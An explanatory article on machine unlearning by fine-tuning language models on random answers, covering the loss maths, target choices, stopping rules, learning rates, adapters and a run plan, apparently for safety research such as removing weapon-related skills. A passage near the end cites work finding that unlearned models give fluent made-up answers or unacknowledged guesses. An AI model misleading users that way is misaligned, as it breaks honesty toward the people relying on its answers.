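# Making a language model forget a task by fine-tuning it on random answers

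## What it means to make a model forget a task

Random-label fine-tuning is a method for making a language model worse at one kind of task. Someone collects questions of that kind, pairs each with an answer picked at random, and trains the model further on the pairs. The method belongs to machine unlearning, the study of how to remove something from a trained model without training a new one.

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) took school science questions and cut the choices to the correct answer and one wrong one. For example, a question might ask which gas plants take in to make sugar, and offer carbon dioxide and helium. They first trained Llama 2, a Meta model with seven billion adjustable parameters, on the correct answers. Then they trained it again on the same questions, but picked one of the two answers to each question at random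 on every pass through the set. If the model forgets the task, it should have no preference between the answers and score about 50 per cent, both on the training questions and on other science questions.

Those other questions turn out to be the hard part. A few basics of machine learning are enough to see why.

### The machinery, briefly

In next-token prediction, a language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate an essay, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A two-choice question can be scored without generating any text. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of each answer and counted the answer with the higher average as the model's choice.

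The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a measure of how far off a prediction was, usually the cross-entropy loss. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token in the training example. For a longer answer, the losses of its tokens add up. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the model gives carbon dioxide a probability of 0.9 and helium 0.1. The loss is 0.11 if the training example has carbon dioxide and 2.30 if it has helium.

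Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient is a list that gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A step moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Developers pretrain a model by running this procedure on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure, starting from the pretrained weights and using a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose.

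When a coin flip picks the training answer, a model that keeps its probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, an average of 1.20. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half always has a loss of 0.69, the lowest average of any split. Over many passes, the training steps therefore push the model toward an even split.

But the loss only rewards the model for splitting its probability evenly among the answers to questions in the forget set, the examples used to make it forget. The model might do this by losing whatever it uses to tell right answers from wrong ones in science generally, or it might change its output on those particular questions and keep everything else. The loss on the forget set can be the same in both cases.

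Only testing on held-out examples, meaning instances of the same task that were not in the forget set, can show whether a model has lost the skill or just changed its answers on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues used the separate training and test portions of each dataset, and removed test questions that also appeared in training. This matters because a skill here means the ability to do a kind of task on new instances. A model could lose a fact, such as that plants take in carbon dioxide, or a memorised textbook paragraph on photosynthesis, and still do well on new exam questions.

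### Why anyone would want this

The safety case for unlearning usually starts with the worry, shared by governments and AI companies, that a general-purpose model could help people without training to design or make chemical and biological weapons. Some researchers have proposed unlearning as a remedy. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) are sceptical of that proposal, but they explain well why the target has to be broader than a list of documents. A developer can remove a particular paper on virus design from the training data, but a model can learn how to synthesise a toxic molecule from a great deal of ordinary chemistry, most of which is worth keeping. Researchers therefore tend to test for the ability itself, often with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and treat a lower score after unlearning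 as progress.

Developers may also want a model to forget tasks that an ordinary product doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues mention questions unrelated to the application a model serves, such as chemistry homework put to a bank's customer assistant. Random answers don't suit that case well, since the bank would presumably want the assistant to decline rather than guess. Arithmetic is a better example, because many systems already pass calculations to outside tools, and if every calculation goes to a tool, nobody sees the model's own guess. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) raises the question of whether models would become more efficient and robust if they lost abilities that such tools make redundant.

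### Three aims under one name

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for at least three different aims, and the bank's case already mixes two of them.

Stopping a behaviour means changing the model's output so that it no longer includes unwanted text, such as insults or instructions for a crime. A refusal, an irrelevant sentence and a blank line all count as success.

Removing a skill requires more, because the model should do no better than chance on new instances of the task, and an evaluator has to find such instances to test this. A refusal doesn't show that the skill is gone, since a model can decline a problem that it would solve under a different prompt.

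The oldest aim is to delete the influence of training data. It also has the most exact test of success, that the model behaves as if certain records had never been in the training set. The motive is often legal, since the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers have asked what that right should mean for a model already trained on the data. For this aim, the forget set must be those exact records, whereas for removing a skill it can be any representative sample of the task, whether or not the model trained on it.

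The literature often treats removing the influence of data and removing a capability as one goal. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, defines the problem as erasing the influence of a target and removing the associated capabilities. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of data and to use other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, for the other aims. Their main example supports the distinction even if one rejects their terms. A company trains a model on worked mathematics solutions that it took from another firm's model without permission, the model gets better at mathematics, and the company must then make the model unlearn the solutions. A model that refuses every problem in that dataset will pass a test of whether it still answers them, but it will also keep its improved mathematical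 ability.

Removing training data can also fail to remove a behaviour. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, which is equivalent to having deleted them all. But it does contain people's holiday snapshots from places like Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces something very like him.

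A model trained on random labels to guess between two answers will still give the correct one half the time. This is the desired result if the goal is to remove a skill, but it isn't enough if the model should never give a certain answer.

### From image classifiers to whole skills

Researchers have tried random labels for all three aims, starting with the deletion of data. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) worked with small networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They compared their own method with four simple baselines, one of which was to give each image to be forgotten a random class and fine-tune on the whole training set. They judged the results against a network retrained from scratch without those images.

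The baseline looked reasonably effective when the target was an entire class. The network misclassified 88 to 90 per cent of the images in that class, about the same as random guessing among ten classes, while the retrained network misclassified all of them. The baseline did badly when the target was a hundred images from a class, and in one of the two datasets the network still classified all hundred correctly.

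The retrained network got only 15 per cent of those hundred images wrong in one dataset and 19 per cent in the other, because it had learned the class from the remaining pictures. A network that guessed at random on the hundred images would do worse than one that had never seen them, so it would have forgotten too much. Golatkar and colleagues also found that after random-label training, the uncertainty of the predictions on the forgotten images clustered around chance level. This did not happen in the retrained network, so an attacker could use the difference to work out which images someone had tried to hide. The network trained on random labels also regained its accuracy on those images after little retraining, which they took as a sign that most of the information was still in the weights.

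In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed relabelling, previously used as a baseline, as a way to meet GDPR requests. Their version draws the new label only from the incorrect ones. With a hundred classes this hardly differs from a random draw, but with two the new label is always the other class. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy on the target class fell to almost nothing within five passes, while continuing to train without the class left it at around 40 per cent after ten. They also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. It identified 97 per cent of the target records before relabelling and none after one pass. These results are better than the earlier ones, but Graves and colleagues caution that passing such tests does not measure how much information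 the model has retained.

Researchers began applying unlearning to language models in 2023 and 2024, with two different aims. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) wanted to stop harmful answers. They combined gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the original answers, with a "random mismatch" term that trains the model to give unrelated replies to harmful prompts. In OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the share of harmful answers fell from 47 to 6 per cent on prompts in the forget set and from 53 to 7 per cent on new ones. Gradient ascent alone reduced these shares to 1 and 3 per cent, so the random replies do not explain the drop. In this model at least, they seem to have improved output on ordinary prompts. Much of the unlearned models' output on harmful prompts was blank space or gibberish. The paper says this is acceptable for its aim, but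 it is weak evidence that the models had lost the ability to compose a harmful answer.

In *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024) wanted to delete the influence of copyrighted text. Running text has no separate labels to randomise, so they trained the model to predict, at each position, a token drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. Retraining from scratch would have cost far too much, so they estimated how accurate a retrained model would be from the original model's accuracy on similar text it had not trained on. For a hundred books, random labels lowered next-token accuracy from 55.3 to 51.9 per cent, close to the estimated target of 50.7. For two thousand files of computer code, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 78.0 per cent, still well above the target of 72.9, and the model's score on a programming test dropped from 16.5 to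 11.0. They also argue that random guessing is the wrong behaviour to aim for, because if a passage appears twice in the training data and only one copy has to be removed, a retrained model would still predict it well.

A drop of three or four points was close to ideal for forgetting the books, but someone trying to remove a skill would consider it a failure.

Zhang and colleagues took up that remaining aim by testing whether forgetting spreads from the questions in the forget set to new questions from the same task. Earlier researchers studying how unlearning generalises had mostly tested whether it damaged tasks that nobody had targeted. Zhang and colleagues used 21 tasks, including physical common sense, reading comprehension and entailment, which is judging whether one sentence follows from another. Forgetting generally spread to new entailment questions, but on the easier school science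 questions the model still picked the right answer most of the time.

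## Choosing the random answers

The random answers in a forget set can come from several sources. For the question about the gas that plants take in, the simplest is a coin flip between carbon dioxide and helium, which gives the right answer about half the time. A trainer could also use helium every time. If the task has no fixed options, the replacement could be tokens drawn from the model's entire vocabulary, or a well-written sentence about something else. Instead of drawing answers, the trainer could use a soft target, which directly trains the model to give the possible answers equal probabilities.

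The two-option question is simple enough to work out on paper where most of these choices lead.

### A coin flip between two answers

Assume that there are two possible answers, each a single token, and that the model divides all its probability between them. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and z its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The model computes a score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities, so z is the correct answer's score minus the other answer's score. z is 0 when p is 0.5 and 2.2 when p is 0.9.

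With a coin flip, the expected loss is

L = −½ ln p − ½ ln(1−p)

Training moves z against the slope of this loss. Since dp/dz = p(1−p), the first term contributes −½(1−p) to the slope and the second contributes ½p, so

dL/dz = p − ½

The slope is zero only at p = ½, where the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. At p = 0.9 the loss is 1.204 and the slope is 0.4, so a gradient step lowers p. At p = 0.3 the slope is −0.2, so a step raises p. Training on random labels therefore moves the model toward chance whether it starts above or below it, and the model answers correctly more often on questions it used to get wrong.

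At p = 0.9, the slope of 0.4 is the average of 0.9 for a helium label and −0.1 for a carbon dioxide label, so one wrong label moves a confident model nine times as far as one correct label moves it back. At p = ½, the slopes are ½ and −½, which average to zero, but each individual step still moves the model off the minimum.

### Answers that are always wrong

If the trainer always uses helium, the wrong answer, as the label, the loss is −ln(1−p) and the slope is p. At p = 0.9 that is more than twice the average slope of the coin flip, so flipped labels lower p faster at the start. But the slope is still ½ at p = ½ and reaches zero only when p does, so training continues past chance into systematic error. A model that is reliably wrong on two-option questions still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and anyone who notices can take the other answer.

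A trainer using flipped labels could stop when the model's accuracy falls to chance, but the model will reach chance on different questions at different times. Zhang and colleagues used flipped labels only to check their main method, and the tasks that were hard to make the model forget with random labels were also hard with flipped ones.

With more than two options, it matters whether the draw includes the correct one. A uniform draw over K options pulls each toward a probability of 1/K. For four options, the lowest loss is ln 4, or 1.386, and the model should score 25 per cent. If the draw leaves out the correct option, as in the relabelling method of Graves and colleagues, training pulls that option toward zero and the other three toward one third each. The model then needs to recognise the correct answer to avoid it, so this is a poor way to remove a skill, though it may be acceptable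 if the aim is to stop a particular answer from ever appearing.

### Tokens instead of options

The calculation so far is simplified, because a language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, which for Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens. Let a and b be the probabilities of the correct and the wrong answer, which no longer add up to 1. The slope is a − ½ for the correct answer's score, b − ½ for the wrong answer's score, and the token's own probability for every other token's score.

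Suppose a model isn't used to the question format and gives the two answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Both slopes are then close to −½, so random-label training begins by raising both probabilities. The model learns to reply with one of the two options before their probabilities become much more equal. Zhang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their model on the correct answers, which presumably prevented most of this. They also computed the loss only on the answer, so the training did not disturb how the model predicts the question's text.

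Answers of more than one token can make the model appear to have a preference when it has none. Suppose "carbon dioxide" takes two tokens and "helium" one. At the lowest possible loss, the model gives "carbon" and "helium" a probability of one half each, and gives "dioxide" a probability of 1 after "carbon". Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by the average probability of its tokens, which gives carbon dioxide 0.75 and helium 0.5. The evaluator would therefore record carbon dioxide as the model's choice. This error raises measured accuracy when the correct answer is longer and lowers it when the wrong answer is longer. The errors cancel over a test set only if correct and wrong answers are about equally long, which is worth checking before training. Single-token answers such as "yes" and "no" avoid the problem.

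### Redrawing the labels or fixing them once

Zhang and colleagues redrew the answers in each epoch (each pass through the forget set), for up to a hundred epochs. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method for image classifiers, called successive random labels. In each epoch, the program redraws the labels of the forget set uniformly from all the classes, and the network trains on these and the correctly labelled retain set together. Zhang and colleagues used no retain set.

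The alternative is to flip the coin once per question and keep the result. Each question then has a single training answer, so the model can reduce the loss to zero by memorising the answers. Large networks can do this. Cadet and colleagues cite an earlier finding that they easily fit images with random labels, which is only possible by memorising each image's label. About half of the fixed answers are also correct, so on those questions the procedure is ordinary fine-tuning.

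Accuracy on the forget set doesn't distinguish a model that has memorised fixed random labels from one that guesses, because both agree with the true answers about half the time. The memorising model is nearly certain of each answer, so its loss on the training labels is near zero, while the guessing model assigns probabilities near one half and has a loss near 0.693. A training loss well below 0.693 is therefore a warning sign that the model is learning the labels one by one. Such a model might also keep the skill intact for new questions, since the loss doesn't penalise this, but that would need to be tested.

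Redrawing the random labels each epoch helps only over enough epochs. In a single epoch, redrawn and fixed labels are the same. After five epochs, one question in sixteen has had the same label every time. After a hundred, about 96 per cent of the questions have had the correct label between 40 and 60 times, which is close to the even split in the formula. Yao and colleagues made only one pass when they trained on random tokens, but a hundred books gave them about 12 million token positions, and the model saw each draw only once, so it could not learn any of them through repetition.

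### Random labels as a uniform target

With a soft target, the trainer doesn't need to draw random answers. In the two-option case, it sets the target probability of each answer to ½, so the slope is p − ½ at every step instead of switching between values such as 0.9 and −0.1. This keeps the expected gradient the same and removes the noise from random draws.

The same holds for a vocabulary of V tokens. If the program draws the training token uniformly, each token i turns up with probability 1/V, and the expected loss is

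−(1/V) Σ ln pᵢ = ln V + KL(U‖P)

Here P is the model's distribution over the next token and U is the uniform distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Since ln V is a constant, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives every token the same probability. This uniform distribution also has the maximum entropy, meaning the greatest uncertainty about the next token.

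Maximum-entropy unlearning trains the model toward this state directly. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) write its loss as a cross-entropy against a target of 1/V for every token, which is the left-hand side of the equation above. Random-token training is therefore a noisy way to minimize this loss.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the divergence the other way round, KL(P‖U), which equals ln V minus the model's entropy. The minimum is in the same place, but the route to it differs. In the two-option case the slope of their loss works out as z·p(1−p):

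| Probability of the correct answer | Slope with random labels | Slope with KL(P‖U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.198 |
| 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.007 |

When the model is near chance, training on random labels and minimizing KL(P‖U) are almost identical. When the model is sure of an answer, random labels give their largest gradient and KL(P‖U) gives almost none. An example from Yuan and colleagues is consistent with this. After one epoch of their training, a model still repeated a target answer word for word, and after two it produced gibberish. The learning rate was also still rising during the first epoch, so the shape of the loss may not be the whole explanation.

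Entesari and colleagues worry that both gradients shrink as the model approaches uniformity, which slows training. Their alternative works on the scores before the model converts them into probabilities, and penalises the squared difference between the highest score and the average one. They describe its gradient as non-vanishing, although it also goes to zero as the difference does. Close to uniformity, however, the gradient of the cross-entropy is smaller than that of the squared difference by a factor of roughly the vocabulary size, which hardly matters with two options but matters a good deal with 32,000 tokens.

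Most research on uniform targets has tried to remove facts or texts. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used one to try to remove a skill. They trained a model on arithmetic, then pushed its output toward a uniform distribution on multiplication and division and trained it normally on addition and subtraction. On held-out problems, the model then got 80 per cent of the additions and subtractions right and 1.3 per cent of the multiplications and divisions. Chance accuracy is close to zero when a model has to write out a number, so 1.3 per cent is close to chance. The figure doesn't show whether the model wrote wrong numbers or no numbers.

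### One formula for several methods

Yao and colleagues put these choices into one formula. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

−Σ E[ln P(q | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)] − Σ ln P(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

The second sum is ordinary training on text r from the retain set, and a trainer can leave it out. The first sum runs over the positions of a text w in the forget set. At each position the model sees the original text up to that point, and the training token q comes from a reference distribution Q. Choosing a method mostly means choosing Q. They fit four methods into the formula, and single-token answers to multiple-choice questions fit as well:

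| Method | Reference distribution Q | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|
| Random option | Equal probability for each answer option | An even split among the options |
| Flipped label, two options | The wrong answer only | Confidently wrong answers |
| Random token | Equal probability for every token in the vocabulary | An even split over the vocabulary |
| Incompetent teacher | The predictions of a network with random weights | Nearly the same as random tokens |
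| Adversarial token | The model's likeliest token other than the original | A confident near miss |
| Gradient ascent | The original token, with the sign of the first sum reversed | No minimum, since the loss can rise without limit |

Gradient ascent fits only because of the reversed sign, so it isn't really a choice of distribution. It specifies what the model should stop predicting but not what it should predict instead. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, point out that the probability taken from the original token may move to one other token, such as a synonym, leaving the model as confident as before. A uniform Q prevents this, at least if training gets near the minimum of the loss.

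The adversarial token is the full-vocabulary counterpart of the flipped label. Yao and colleagues compared it with random tokens on the two thousand code files. Adversarial tokens lowered next-token accuracy to 75.1 per cent, about three points lower than random tokens did and closer to the estimated target. The model also scored about one point lower on the programming test, a difference of two problems out of 164. On the hundred books, the two methods performed almost equally. Because Yao and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Q, and it gives little reason to prefer either method.

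### Why free text is harder

In a multiple-choice task, every random answer is still a plausible reply. "Helium" is a sensible response to a question about gases, so the model only has to unlearn which of two sensible replies is right. When the random answers come from the whole vocabulary, nearly every one is nonsense in context. Training on them teaches the model to predict noise after ordinary text, which affects how it predicts language in general as well as how it does the task.

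Yuan and colleagues give sample answers to questions from TOFU, a widely used set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, a model trained toward maximum entropy replied with fragments of words from several languages run together. When asked for another author's book titles, it repeated a single Cyrillic letter. A network with random weights, which this kind of training tries to imitate, answered the same question by repeating "depois", Portuguese for "afterwards".

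Entesari and colleagues found a similar effect with their own loss. They had a language model grade the output for fluency from 0 to 10, and the grade for a three-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 9.8 to 7.8 after unlearning. They trace the drop to the forget set and regard it as a side effect of successful unlearning, since the model no longer has the knowledge to form a coherent answer there. But their comparison model, which had never trained on the forget set, scored 9.7 while mostly failing to give the right answers, so a lack of knowledge evidently isn't enough to make a model incoherent. A likelier cause, which they also mention as a possibility, is the strong push toward uniform output.

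One remedy, used by Zhai and colleagues, is to train the model to give equal scores to only the K most likely tokens at each position. They take the list of tokens from the original model and keep it fixed. They also do this only for the first few tokens of each sensitive passage, because they expect the rest to follow from them, as "dioxide" follows from "carbon". On TOFU with Llama 2, their model scored 0.81 for fluency, compared with 0.86 for the original model and 0.48 for the full-vocabulary method of Entesari and colleagues. With a newer Llama model, the full-vocabulary method also scored 0.81, so the damage depends a lot on the model. Zhai and colleagues also trained their model to keep its original predictions on the ordinary words of each answer, which may explain part of their advantage.

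A fluent but unrelated reply, such as those Yao, Xu and Liu paired with harmful prompts, avoids gibberish. But it trains the model toward a particular text rather than an even spread of probability across possible answers, so the model can learn to change the subject while remaining just as sure of the answer. Fluent replies with made-up facts on the same subject have the further drawback of misleading users more than an open admission of ignorance would, according to Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They also count arbitrary output as dishonest when the model doesn't acknowledge that it can't answer.

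Another option is to train the model to answer "I don't know". This is the kindest choice for users, but it may leave the knowledge in place. Yuan and colleagues replaced the answers to one per cent of the TOFU questions with refusals picked at random from a list of a hundred. After training, the model's replies shared almost no words with the original answers, but it still gave the tokens of those answers an average probability of 0.72, compared with 0.004 under the maximum-entropy loss. Gu and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to refuse still did well on multiple-choice questions about the material it was supposed to forget.

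For some free-text skills, random answers are still simple to choose. The right answer to a multiplication problem is a number, so a trainer could draw random numbers of the same length and redraw them on every pass. A random two-digit number would be correct one time in ninety, and the model would still reply with numbers rather than noise. But the objection from Gu and colleagues still applies, because a user who gets 47 for 6 times 9 can't tell that the model was guessing.

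## Running the training and deciding when to stop

Once the random answers are ready, a trainer has to decide how hard and how long to train on them. Zhang and colleagues' settings are a good starting point, but their rule for when to stop needs changing.

### The protocol in order

Zhang and colleagues first cut the questions in all 21 tasks to two options, the correct answer and a wrong one picked at random. This makes leftover knowledge easier to see. A model that can rule out only one of three wrong answers scores 33 per cent with four options, where chance is 25 per cent, but 67 per cent with two, where chance is 50 per cent.

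They then dropped examples longer than 2,048 characters, limited each training, validation and test set to 1,000 examples, and removed test questions that also appeared in training. Such a filter can miss reworded questions. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found pairs of questions in WMDP that asked the same thing with the clauses swapped. If one of the pair is in the forget set and the other is in the test set, forgetting will seem to spread further than it does. Even a few repeats can matter. In an early draft, Deeb and Roger used a set of invented people's birthdays in which some names appeared twice. When they replaced the duplicates, one of their main results reversed.

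Training had two stages, both on all the weights of Llama 2 7B, with three examples per step and the loss computed on the response only:

| Setting | Learning the task | Forgetting it |
|---|---|---|
| Training answer | The correct one | Either one, redrawn each epoch |
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Longest run | 100 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Ends early if | Training accuracy reaches 99% | Test accuracy drops below 50% |

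From the first stage they kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest validation accuracy.

### Why train on correct answers first

The first stage establishes the model's maximum score before forgetting. Without it, a score of 55 per cent after forgetting could mean either that the model lost nearly all of its ability at the task or that it never had much.

The drawback is that the model has only just learned part of what it forgets. Suppose a pretrained model scores 60 per cent on a task where chance is 50 per cent, rises to 90 after fine-tuning and falls to 65 after training on random answers. It has lost 25 of its 40 points above chance but is still better than it was at the start. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in several tasks.

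Newly learned knowledge may also be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested whether the others came back. For facts from pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88 per cent of the original model's. For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning just before the unlearning, it returned to less than 35 per cent with two of the three unlearning methods, one of which was training on wrong answers. The birthdays are only one dataset, but the result is a reason to run the random-label stage on the pretrained model as well.

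### What the learning rate means

A large enough learning rate will make a model forget anything, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They chose 0.0001 because forgetting then happened gradually over several epochs. A model that has lost its general abilities also scores about 50 per cent on two-option questions, so a score at chance is weak evidence of targeted forgetting unless the model can still do other things. Deeb and Roger's main results include only runs in which accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than a twentieth. The learning rate can also be too low, since a model that doesn't forget a task at 0.0001 might forget it at a higher rate with tolerable side effects.

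The learning rate of 0.0001 doesn't carry over to other optimisers. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, the plain update rule given earlier, and clipped the gradient at 1. If the limit applies to the gradient's total length, as is usual, each step moves the weights a distance of at most 0.0001, and a full run of 100 epochs, or about 33,400 steps, moves them at most 3.3. Adam, a more common optimiser, rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. With seven billion weights, the first Adam step at 0.0001 moves them a distance of about 8, which is more than the entire forgetting run could.

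### The trouble with stopping below 50 per cent

The forgetting stage ended as soon as test accuracy dropped below 50 per cent. But accuracy on a finite test set is noisy. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 55 per cent has a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 50 on any one check. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one such score is 76 per cent. Successive checkpoints are similar to each other, so the real figure would be lower, but each extra check still raises the chance of stopping too early.

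The published results seem to show the effect. Of the 19 tasks whose accuracies Zhang and colleagues list, eight ended at exactly 0.50. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions usually scores between 0.47 and 0.53, and its score rounds to 0.50 only about a quarter of the time. It is therefore more likely that training stopped when these eight models reached 0.50 than that they had settled at that level.

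The rule also means the test set influenced the training, so it no longer gives an independent measurement. The ceiling has the same problem for tasks with no validation set, because Zhang and colleagues used the test set to choose the fine-tuned checkpoint.

These errors mostly exaggerate forgetting. Tasks that stayed well above 50 per cent went through all 100 epochs, so the finding that forgetting often fails to spread doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because tasks that resisted forgetting got more training. Zhang and colleagues report that training on random answers to commonsense questions was especially damaging to other tasks. Most of those runs never dropped below 50 per cent, so some of the damage may come from the extra training steps.

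### A fixed budget and a separate validation set

A cleaner rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance, use the same number for every task, and keep the final checkpoint. The trainer uses a validation set to choose the learning rate and evaluates the model on the test set only once, at the end. Publishing validation accuracy for every epoch lets readers see whether accuracy stayed at chance or only passed through it.

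A fixed training budget suits random labels because extra epochs don't push the model past an even split between the possible answers. Gradient ascent has no such limit, so researchers who use it or compare it with other methods often need a stopping threshold. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning documents, ends each run at the first epoch in which the score for knowledge the model should keep falls below 70. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) stops when the retain loss, which starts at about 0.3, rises above 0.4.

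Stopping earlier doesn't always limit the damage. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) added a finishing stage to several unlearning methods and tried both shorter budgets and using held-out examples to decide when to stop. When the stage followed gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, the model's general utility was zero in all five runs.

How long to train depends on whether it is enough to change the model's answers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tracked several methods over five epochs on a 27-billion-parameter model. Forgetting improved mainly in the first two or three epochs, but performance on material the model should retain generally kept falling after that.

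The inside of a model may take much longer to change than its output. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text with the missing rules, but they lost the ability to use those rules to interpret text only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

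Luo and colleagues also found that the number of steps needed to change the output was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number needed to lose the internal representations was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubled the time the first took and quadrupled the time the second took. These patterns match how far Adam moves a weight in t steps. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the weight moves about ηt, so covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. When the steps are random, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/η².

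That scaling result came from fine-tuning on restricted text rather than random answers, so it may not hold here. If it does, stopping when accuracy first reaches chance will probably leave the skill's underlying representations in place. Redrawing the random labels also adds noise to every training step, which might degrade those representations faster than a soft target would, but this would need testing.

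### Searching for a learning rate

Yao and colleagues published an early sweep of these settings in 2024, using the GitHub code files described earlier and Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. They varied the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ with four training steps, then varied the number of steps from 1 to 32 at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. High rates or many steps sharply worsened the model's predictions on both the code and general text for most methods, including training on random tokens. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on similar code was much more stable.

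They recommend training for four steps and searching for the learning rate in two rounds. The first round tests rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ at intervals of 10⁻⁵, and the second searches more finely around the rate whose result comes closest to their estimated target.

The advice on step count is weaker than it looks, because more steps seem to have meant smaller batches, and the results can't separate the two effects. Batch sizes ranged from 85 to 2,720 sequences, on a forget set of 2,720. One pass over that set takes 32 steps at the smallest batch size and one step at the largest, exactly the range in the step-count sweep. Four steps would also be far too few for redrawn labels to average out on a small set of questions.

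Searching from coarse to fine is still sensible, but the best values change with the model. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) searched over the learning rate and a loss weight together, and settled on a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for models with 20 and 50 million parameters and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for models with 124 and 210 million.

### Adding retain data

A trainer can limit side effects by adding ordinary training on a retain set:

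L = L_forget + λL_retain

A larger λ protects other abilities more but may weaken the forgetting. The order of the steps also matters. *OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, found that under an earlier way of alternating between the forget and retain sets, retain steps easily undid the forgetting and results were unstable. It instead uses three retain steps for each forget step.

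Suitable retain data can come from outside the original training set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that training on text the model itself had generated greatly reduced unwanted forgetting, even at high learning rates. However, most of the experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer.

The retain set should not contain correctly answered questions from the target task. Training on them would reward the model for distinguishing the forget set from similar questions instead of losing the skill. Deeb and Roger deliberately set up such a case with invented birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82 per cent on the others, but retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83 per cent.

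### All the weights or a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which sets the size of the adapter, and α is a scaling constant. In ordinary fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning. The adapters needed about ten times the learning rate and worked best when applied to all layers and trained with small batches. For unlearning, *LUNE* (2025) recommends a rank of 8 or 16.

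The labels need redrawing even when the adapter is small. A rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model still has about three million parameters, which is more than enough to memorise 1,000 random binary labels.

Adapters disturb the model's earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. This helps limit side effects, but it could be a disadvantage if the aim is to remove the skill from the weights. A developer who releases the adapter as a separate file has not removed the skill from the model, since users can run the model without the adapter.

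### A run plan

The following plan is for removing science question answering from an open model of about eight billion parameters. It uses Adam to train a rank-16 adapter on all layers. The numbers are starting points and haven't been shown to be optimal.

1. Collect 2,500 questions after removing exact and reworded duplicates. Use 1,000 as the forget set, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing.
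2. Score the pretrained model on the validation questions and on several unrelated tasks.
3. Fine-tune on the correct answers and keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Score it on the unrelated tasks again.
4. From that checkpoint, train on redrawn random answers for 50 epochs with a batch size of 16, which gives about 3,150 steps. Do this at learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴.
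5. Reject any rate at which an unrelated score falls by more than a twentieth from its level in step 3. Of the others, choose the one whose validation accuracy is closest to 50 per cent on average over the last ten epochs.
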